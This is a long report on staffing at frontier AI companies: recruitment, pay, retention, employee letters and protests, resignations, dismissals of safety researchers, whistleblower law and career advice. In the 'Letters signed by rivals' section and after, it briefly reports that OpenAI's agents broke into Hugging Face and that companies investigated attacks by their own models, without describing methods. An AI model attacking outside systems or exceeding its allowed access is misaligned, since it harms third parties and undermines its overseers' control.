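People who leave an AI company can also add to the competition by starting their own. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known work on game-playing AI, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three colleagues left to start Discovery Loop.

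Noncompete agreements limit workers' ability to follow pay, equity and job openings to a rival company. Companies have used strict ones to keep elite researchers, Fortune (2025) reports. California won't enforce most of them, but Britain often will, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had bound some of its British staff for up to a year. Those people may be able to return to work soonest at a nonprofit or a university.

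### From universities to companies

Companies have been drawing researchers out of universities for about two decades. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson showed in *Science* in 2023 that 21 per cent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. In a 2021 paper, Jurowetzki and colleagues traced researchers' careers through their publications and found that deep learning researchers and the most cited researchers were the most likely to move. Those who moved were cited more at first, but the advantage faded.

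Since 2022 the flow into industry has levelled off. Stanford HAI gives these numbers of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, from an annual survey of university departments:

| First job | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 72 | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Industry's share of these jobs dropped from 77 to 65 per cent because universities took nearly all the extra graduates. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain. It is some evidence against one, but some of the academic jobs are presumably temporary, and the people in them may join companies later. The figures also end before Meta's recruiting drive.

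The nine people in the government row are too few to staff an agency that is supposed to check the frontier companies' work. Any government that wants such an agency will have to recruit experienced people, whom companies pay far more.

Computing power, like pay, draws researchers to companies. According to Ahmed and colleagues, companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Someone who wants to study the most capable systems while they are being built has to work at a company or have its permission. 80,000 Hours lists better models, more computing power and stronger collaborators as reasons why safety research may go better at companies. The advantage is smaller for research on freely downloadable models, which are only months behind the most capable ones. METR's staff at Anthropic also have nearly the same access as the company's own employees, but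 there are only six of them.

Companies can also become less attractive to researchers. In 2025 DeepMind made its internal review of papers stricter and began delaying some of them by six months, to stop rivals from benefiting. Zeki's researchers think this weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

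### Where the vacancies are

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 twenty-one months later, an average gain of more than 200 people a month. OpenAI listed over 450 open jobs in the United States in February 2026. For comparison, the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, some of them at these same companies.

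People mainly enter that smaller field through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced safety researchers for a few months. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme, or about eighteen applicants per place (MATS, 2026). By comparison, Anthropic hires 120 people about every two and a half weeks.

The evidence so far mostly eases some critics' worry that safety training supplies the companies with capabilities researchers. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS training programme, looked up the public profiles of people who had finished the programme before 2025. About 80 per cent still worked on AI safety. Roughly a quarter of those were at for-profit companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a third were at nonprofits. The rest worked independently, at universities or, in about 6 per cent of cases, for governments.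 Another 10 per cent of all the alumni worked on AI capabilities, but only about six people did so at a frontier company.

Even a few people can matter if they do the most consequential work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who said in 2024 that they worked on capabilities. One worked on start-ups meant to make AI safer. The other two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment research. 80,000 Hours considers building larger models the work most likely to speed up dangerous AI.

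A later MATS survey is less useful for counting jobs. Its 123 respondents volunteered, and the share who reported working at a "frontier lab" ranges from 50 to 100 per cent between cohorts, while nearly all respondents also reported working for a safety organisation. The survey is more useful on what people gained from the programme. They most often mentioned research skill (32 people) and a stronger CV (30), both of which would also help someone get a capabilities job. None of this evidence covers what happened to the applicants MATS turned away.

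**New entrants** have the least bargaining power. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) finds that twelve large technology companies hired about 65 per cent fewer new graduates than in 2019, and early-stage start-ups about 76 per cent fewer. SignalFire invests in start-ups and has an interest in the subject, but the drop is too large for bias to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the twelve, but they recruit from the same pool. Fortune (2026) reports that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for coaching before an interview at Anthropic.

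A senior researcher can refuse a project because a rival would quickly hire her. A graduate with no other offer can't set conditions, because her manager has many other applicants to choose from. But she has no unvested shares yet, so she would give up much less money by turning the job down or leaving early than by leaving two years later.

**People outside research** also get equity, at least at Anthropic. In 2024 the company advertised for an assistant to manage leaders' calendars and expenses, at $140,000 to $190,000 plus shares. Options it granted that year let employees buy shares at $1.30 on average, and the shares listed at $83. An assistant with a hypothetical 20,000 of those options would have had a gain of more than $1.6 million. She may be less free to leave than a famous researcher, because no rival would replace her unvested shares with a comparable grant.

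SignalFire estimates that 9.2 per cent of staff at six frontier companies work in recruiting and human resources and 5.1 per cent in finance, both higher shares than at older technology giants. These staff find the engineers and raise the money. In 2025, 95 per cent of people offered sales and marketing jobs at Anthropic accepted, compared with 88 per cent for technical jobs, according to SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025).

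Contractors don't get this kind of pay or equity. Wired reported in September 2025 that people who rated the answers of Google's AI for outside firms earned between about $18 and $32 an hour, and that one firm had just dismissed more than 200 of them. Their work also improves the models, but they have no shares to lose and little hope of being heard.

### What AI workers say they want

Surveys of AI workers have mostly been about weapons. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. More than three-quarters were positive or neutral. Interesting problems were among the main attractions, and discomfort with how the military would use the work was the main deterrent.

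In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed their colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics. So AI researchers, like the participants in Bartling and Özdemir's experiment, seem to object to particular uses. When Zhang's team asked what affected respondents' decisions to move abroad, professional opportunities came first, and just under half said a country's immigration policies mattered.

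About 68 per cent of Zhang's respondents wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, as did about 70 per cent of the 2,778 researchers whom Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Concern is therefore common, and was so before the current race. But answering a survey requires no sacrifice, and these surveys didn't measure how much pay researchers would give up for their views. They also didn't include recruiters, sales staff or the people who build data centres.

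Financial Express (2026) reported that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by September 2026. Signing was voluntary, so at least that many employees support pacing, but we can't use the count to estimate what share of the workforce does.

Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan very different reasons why people leave. They mentioned generous offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race, but not safety. Departures like these support the worry that a company that paused alone would lose some of its best people.

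### Who remains

When worried employees are more likely than others to leave a company, its workforce becomes less worried on average. The size of this change depends on how fast the company hires.

Imagine a company of 1,000 people, 300 of whom are seriously worried about its work. Fifty people leave, and 15 per cent of the new recruits are worried. The table shows what share of the staff is worried afterwards:

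| | Leavers are typical of the staff | All 50 leavers are worried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 hires per departure, as at Anthropic in 2025 | 22% | 20% |
| 2 hires per departure, as at DeepMind in 2026 | 29% | 25% |

New recruits cause most of the dilution in the fast-growing company, and it hardly matters who left, whereas in the slower one who leaves matters more than who joins. The 15 per cent is a guess, and Anthropic may well attract a higher share of worried people. But anyone concerned about the culture of a company that doubles in size every year should probably watch its hiring more closely than its resignations.

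Departures can also change the minds of people who stay, because they hear fewer objections and find it more awkward to raise their own. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at frontier companies because colleagues might change your mind for reasons you wouldn't endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks you are unlikely to reverse your views completely at a company whose leaders take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Colleagues may also change your mind with good arguments.

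People who stay at an AI company may still worry about what AI will do. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with much of his warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on making AI do what people intend.

Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well. That is one man's impression, but it is roughly what one would expect if worried people had been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. Each person who moves may gain more sympathetic colleagues, but OpenAI then has one fewer person to object.

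## What happened when AI employees objected or left

Employees of AI companies who dislike what their employer is doing have signed letters, talked to journalists and quit, with very uneven results. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got their dismissed chief executive back within five days. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival companies asked for a way to slow the race, but no government has yet set a binding limit on the speed of AI development.

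### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google took a contract to help. When employees heard about it in early 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. The signers were just under 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company.

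The employees got most of what they wanted. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out the following March, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees deserve most of the credit, since managers had defended the contract until the protest. But Google also needed to keep scarce machine-learning researchers, and the contract was worth only about $9 million at first, though managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

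Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work. In 2024 it won a contract for Maven software worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. There is no good public estimate of how long Google's departure delayed the project, if it did at all. Employees who didn't want to build the technology themselves got what they wanted, but the protest didn't stop the Pentagon from getting it.

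Later protests at Google were less successful. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. The next month, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to drop its military customers. That was about 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff, about the same share as in 2018. *TIME* reported that August that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. By then military work was a bigger business, and Google had been laying people off for two years.

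### The staff who restored a chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. By Monday, 490 employees had signed a letter telling the board to resign and to bring back Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Euro2day's *Ανταρσία στην OpenAI*. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, signed the letter even though he had helped to remove Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

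Because Microsoft had offered to hire them, OpenAI's staff risked much less by quitting than employees usually do. They also had a financial reason to save the company, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued it at $86 billion, and the sale would have fallen through if the company collapsed. The letter wasn't the only pressure on the board, since investors also wanted Altman back, but the board couldn't have run the company after losing nine-tenths of its staff.

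This is the clearest case showing that employees can overrule the people who formally control a frontier company. They defeated a nonprofit board whose legal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. A demand for a slowdown would put the value of employees' shares at risk, so it is unlikely that 90 per cent of them would sign it.

### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who didn't sign the exit papers within sixty days could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

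The news site Vox exposed the terms on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week the company wrote to former employees to say it wouldn't cancel their shares or hold them to the promise.

Kokotajlo had almost no bargaining power of his own. OpenAI gave way because the terms looked indefensible in print, and because it lost almost nothing by dropping a threat it said it had never carried out. Kokotajlo shares the credit with the journalist who broke the story and with whoever gave her the documents. Because of this small concession, everyone who has left OpenAI since then can criticise it without losing vested shares.

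In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat counted eleven current or former OpenAI researchers among them, as well as one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. They were a tiny share of either company's staff. They wanted AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to stop anyone from criticising the company over risks
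- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the whistleblowers' charges thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that Microsoft had reportedly released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. But Platformer also noted that the employees' agreements with OpenAI may have kept them from saying more. If so, they couldn't easily show why they needed the permission to speak that they were asking for.

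OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. No frontier company accepted all four principles as written, though OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to give some of their employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The signers deserve a little credit for that law, which was mostly the work of legislators and campaigners.

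Former employees had better results when they appealed to officials with legal power. In April 2025, a group of them sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt OpenAI's restructuring plan. They warned that the plan would strip both officials of their power to protect the public's interest in the company, Fortune reported. Less than two weeks later, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The former employees had no vote and no work to withhold, but the attorneys general could have blocked the plan. Elon Musk was also suing to stop it, so nobody can say how much the letter influenced the outcome.

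### Letters signed by rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. More than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own leaders to support Anthropic and refuse the same terms (Silberling, 2026, *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*). The signers accused the government of playing on each company's fear that the others would give in, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026).

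This attempt to solve a collective action problem by building trust between rivals failed within days. According to Palazzolo's *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* (2026), OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon that seemed to accept at least some of the terms Anthropic had rejected. Current and former employees complained on social media. The employees who had signed made up far less than 1 per cent of Google's staff and a small fraction of OpenAI's, and they hadn't threatened to do anything if their leaders ignored them.

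"Pacing the Frontier" was much bigger. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed it when it appeared in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the total later rose to 1,386. They asked the US government to help make it possible to slow automated AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier company employees. If she was right, these companies employed about 14,000 to 17,000 people, and a larger share of them signed than the share of Google employees who protested against Maven.

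OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. This was easy because the request was addressed to the government and neither company had to slow down alone. Both companies later paused some training, and in September Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the pauses were partly a response to the growing concern behind the letter. But the companies were also investigating attacks by their own models, and would probably have paused some work even if nobody had signed the letter.

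The clearest sign of the letter's influence is that Amodei borrowed its slogan for his essay. Seeing a thousand names on a public letter also makes an engineer less likely to underestimate her coworkers' scruples, the mistake the traders made in the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues.

### Leaving in public

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Sutskever had led its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the promise. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

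OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its members across other groups. Later that month it set up a safety committee of the board, with Altman as a member. Leike had wanted OpenAI to put safety first, and a new committee doesn't seem to achieve that. Before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic to do similar research, so his work continued outside OpenAI.

**Mrinank Sharma** led the safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues, said the world was "in peril" and wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He made no demands. In a footnote, he mentioned two internal documents that explain his worries in more detail, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

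Anthropic didn't respond to Gizmodo's request for comment, and there is no sign that Sharma's letter changed anything at the company. Two weeks after he left, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though nothing connects the two events. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore complains that the letter lacks specifics and remarks that public resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or for a new start-up. That description doesn't fit Sharma very well, since he hoped to study poetry. Still, readers could tell from his letter that a safety leader was unhappy, but not what they might ask Anthropic to fix.

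**Jacob Coxon** spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon urged researchers to consider calling for different conditions before they train an AI whose mind they don't understand.

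Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger, publicly backed much of what Coxon said. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, according to TheWrap. Nolan thinks this support from current employees set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. A company can dismiss a critic who has left as disgruntled more easily than it can dismiss the head of its own alignment research. Two days later, a spokesperson said that Anthropic would keep testing its models aggressively and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases (The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*).

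Coxon's biggest effect was probably in Washington, where people who had rarely spoken about AI rules began to call for them. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that sources told Semafor Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a Senate bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The sources may have overstated its influence, since Thune had said in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

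Other proposals also came before Coxon's resignation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists two House bills from July, one requiring audits of AI developers and one requiring them to be able to shut their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon quit. California's governor signed a bill on independent AI auditors the day after Coxon quit, but the legislature had already passed it.

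Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Coxon had drawn enormous attention to bills that already existed, but by then he hadn't helped turn any of them into law.

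**David Robinson**, who resigned from OpenAI in October, had overseen the safety reports for twelve major model launches. He admitted in *The Atlantic* that his announcement had become "something of a cliché". Mint quotes him calling for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to show that models will behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

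OpenAI could meet the first demand by hiring people. The second would stop it from building better models until researchers solved a problem nobody knows how to solve. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely in training, but it didn't promise to wait for a solution.

### Zarkesh's argument about staying ahead

Most people who resign accuse their company of caring too little about safety. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic about three months before he published his letter on 26 November, thinks its employees care a great deal, and that this is part of the problem. He had joined in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh's argument goes roughly like this:

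1. Anthropic's staff believe the world is better off if people who understand the risks of AI are the ones building it.
2. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic reason to keep it ahead.
3. That makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle whenever the principle might cause Anthropic to fall behind.
4. Staying ahead pushes rivals to go faster, and Chinese developers can advance by training on the answers of Anthropic's models.
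5. Because the case for staying ahead depends on rivals being worse, the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them.
6. A slowdown needs developers to trust one another, so this distrust makes it harder to agree on one.

He says Anthropic's strategy has shifted accordingly. At first the company wasn't sure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and now it thinks pushing towards recursive self-improvement is desirable. He also cites Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February.

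Zarkesh thinks the fifth step applies to individuals too. Someone who joined Anthropic to do good will find it painful to think that her work may be doing harm. The better she thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to avoid that thought. Zarkesh says he didn't see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left and talked to hundreds of people outside the company.

If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic will tend to underestimate the chance that a rival would hold back too. It might then race even in a stag hunt, where both companies would be willing to stop if each expected the other to. Any agreement to stop would still require judgement, because every measure of AI progress will have real faults, and a company that distrusts its rivals can sincerely object to each measure.

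Karnofsky's low opinion of several rivals could still be right, even though he has an incentive to think badly of them. Zarkesh may be biased too, since someone who gave up a job at Anthropic would like to believe he was right to leave. But he gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next model and moving researchers to safety work, and a company unwilling to fall behind wouldn't have done the last two.

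Zarkesh wants his former colleagues at Anthropic to question the beliefs that got the company this far, and to use its position to help developers agree on a slowdown. He doesn't ask Anthropic to shut down. It is too early to tell whether he has changed anyone's mind. One useful sign would be whether Anthropic accepts a way of measuring progress that puts it at some disadvantage.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

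An employee who objects also has to consider whether she will keep her job. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. According to the three researchers, Wang had coined the term "pacing".

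The fired researchers say OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any company secrets. Korbak says OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. OpenAI accused Wang of accessing an executive's email. She says she once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she also says she told the executive after accidentally clicking on a sensitive message.

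OpenAI says all three researchers repeatedly broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. It also says it found "a significant breach of trust" that their letter doesn't mention (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It hasn't said what the breach was, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Mowshowitz reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, given OpenAI's record, but accepts that the company may have good legal and ethical reasons to keep quiet.

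OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its staff keep talking openly with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it supported all three. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups. Adopting those rules would be better evidence of OpenAI's support than its statement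 of agreement.

The dismissals may do harm even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired will be tempted to avoid all such conversations, and embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to tell them where to look.

### What whistleblower law covers

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. New York's law is broader, but most state laws protect only people who report that someone has broken the law. An employee who believes that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may therefore have no protection if training the model is legal.

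California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for such cases, but it protects only employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, or who report a violation of SB 53 itself. Their job must also be to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a recruiter or a sales manager who learned of a danger would have to rely on other laws. If a covered employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

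The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. He tried to hurry it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

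Even that bill might not have helped Korbak. It protects reports to managers, regulators and members of Congress, but METR is a private nonprofit. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public instead, and few laws protect people who do that.

Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives American employees of listed companies some protection if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees gained this protection in November, when the company listed its shares. The law could protect someone who reports a false statement about safety in a company filing, but it wouldn't do much for someone who reports a danger the company has disclosed, such as human extinction, which Anthropic's filing lists as a risk.

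### Which demands succeeded

Here are the main collective cases, with a rough judgement of what it would have cost the company to agree:

| Demand | People | Cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000, or 5% of staff | Low | Google left and the project continued |
| Bring back Altman, 2023 | Over 700, or more than 90% | High for the board, negative for investors | Won within five days |
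| End OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, 2024 | One public refusal, plus leaked documents | Very low | Won within about a week |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 | Moderate | Partly met, some of it by a later law |
| Keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control, 2025 | A small group of former staff | High | Partly won, through two attorneys general |
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Over 360 | High | OpenAI signed a deal |
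| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | 1,386, perhaps 8–10% | Low to endorse, very high to carry out | Endorsed, with no binding limit |

The number of signers predicts the result poorly. Kokotajlo, acting almost alone, achieved more than the 360 people who signed the Pentagon letter. Employees have mostly won when their own employer could grant the demand without giving up much or waiting for its rivals. The two demands that succeeded despite requiring the employer to give up a lot had help from someone more powerful than the staff, Microsoft in one case and the attorneys general in the other.

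This record partly supports the futility claim. Employees have changed what individual companies do, but that can matter little when another company is ready to take over the work, as with Project Maven. No employees have measurably slowed the race. But the largest attempt to slow it is only a few months old, and its signers used very little of their power, since they asked the government for help and didn't threaten to stop work. Nobody knows what a frontier company would do if a tenth of its researchers refused to start a training run. The events of November 2023 suggest it would at least have to negotiate.

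We can't infer from the public cases how often objecting works, because employees usually go public after they have failed in private. Suppose that employees at one company raise a hundred serious objections in a year, and managers quietly act on forty. Ten of the sixty employees who were turned down go to the press, and two of them then get their way. Newspapers would report two successes out of ten, although 42 of the hundred objections had succeeded. The coverage would be the same if managers had quietly acted on none of the objections and the same ten people had gone to the press.

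Some of these hidden successes surface by accident. Sharma mentioned in his farewell letter that he had recently helped set up "internal transparency mechanisms" at Anthropic, which few outsiders would otherwise have heard of. Many failures are hidden too. Until May 2024, anyone who lost an argument at OpenAI and then resigned had a strong financial reason never to mention it.

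## Advice on whether to join, stay, leave or work elsewhere

Career advice in this field relies mostly on judgement because outsiders know so little about how often objections succeed inside AI companies. Advisers who agree that AI could kill everyone still disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. Some consider certain jobs there among the best anyone could take, while others would turn down all of them.

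### It depends on the job

80,000 Hours, whose verdict is "it's complicated", sorts jobs at frontier companies by their main effect. It thinks well of four kinds:

- technical safety research
- some research and advocacy on how to govern AI
- designing and running the rules a company follows before it releases a model
- information security, such as keeping thieves from copying a model

80,000 Hours thinks people in some jobs, such as security engineering, can reduce the danger from AI even if their employer increases it. Most other jobs, including sales, recruiting, communications, fundraising and building more powerful models, mainly help the company succeed, which speeds up AI. 80,000 Hours advises against taking these jobs unless you trust the company's leaders enough to be enthusiastic about their success.

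Parts of the review are out of date because it was last substantially revised in August 2024. It treats work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, as less likely to speed up dangerous AI. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores, so later stages of training probably produced much of the progress between them. The review also cites a ranking that put Anthropic first on safety before the company dropped its promise to pause. Its advice to judge companies by the sacrifices they make instead of their statements is less dated.

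80,000 Hours made that revision because events of the previous year had made it more worried about these jobs. It narrowed its focus in 2025 to helping the transition to AGI go well, so this question is now central to its work. It has some conflict of interest in advising on Anthropic, because its largest funder is a grant-maker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. The review discloses both the funding and the marriage.

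The review draws on three surveys of people whose expertise 80,000 Hours respects. In the first, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, eleven unnamed experts disagree about whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. One sees many considerations of similar weight on both sides. Another starts from the premise that nobody has a plan for keeping AGI from destroying the world. A third points out that some safety research is so closely tied to capabilities research that it's hard to do only one. The adviser who compared one new researcher with the 6,000 authors at a conference thinks the harm is tiny next to what the researcher could learn. Their answers show that worrying about AI doesn't settle the question, though eleven hand-picked people can't show what experts in general believe.

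80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to bring forward AI that could transform society. It allows exceptions, partly because slowing down now could make progress faster later. If researchers paused for two years while factories kept making chips, the first company to resume could train a much larger model in one jump, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between. This argument is weaker if the pause also limits chips.

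### Two people who joined Anthropic

Karnofsky's reason for thinking that rivals would race anyway explains why he doesn't expect much from staying away. His positive case for working at Anthropic, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, is that a competitive frontier company can do three things:

1. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy.
2. It can try out policies that regulators could later require of everyone.
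3. It can find out what the most capable models do and tell the world.

Whether rivals adopt a precaution depends on its safety tax, the field's term for the money, speed or performance lost by taking it. A rival that cares little about safety might still adopt a filter against misuse if it slows the model by 1 per cent, but not by 30 per cent. Karnofsky thinks precautions with a small safety tax can bring large benefits. He also expects responsible companies to attract better recruits, which would put pressure on the others.

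The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports Karnofsky's case, but they were easy to adopt, and Anthropic loosened the most demanding part of its own. His case is therefore strong for easy precautions but weak for any that would make a company fall behind. Anthropic can do these three things only while it stays near the frontier, so his argument also supports the people who train and sell its models, which a cautious applicant might not want. Karnofsky accepts this, but Zarkesh thinks the same reasoning led Anthropic's staff to give up one principle after another.

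Karnofsky thinks outside groups have their own advantages and can do just as much good, and he doesn't claim that everyone should join. Because estimates of impact are so uncertain, he suggests giving a lot of weight to where you would fit best.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is much less sure about the same move. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in such a catastrophe, and that no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone. In his view, the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

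He joined because he thought this might be the most useful thing he could do, and he expected to learn a lot by seeing a frontier company up close. He works through the main objections in public:

- **Anthropic may do more harm than good.** He guesses that it does more good, though with less confidence than he would like. He adds that his own work could be good even if the company were bad.
- **People who want to restrain AI should work outside.** He supports restraint but thinks the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, since a pause would buy time for exactly that.
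- **Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI.** He agrees that this is a problem and admits that he is adding to it.
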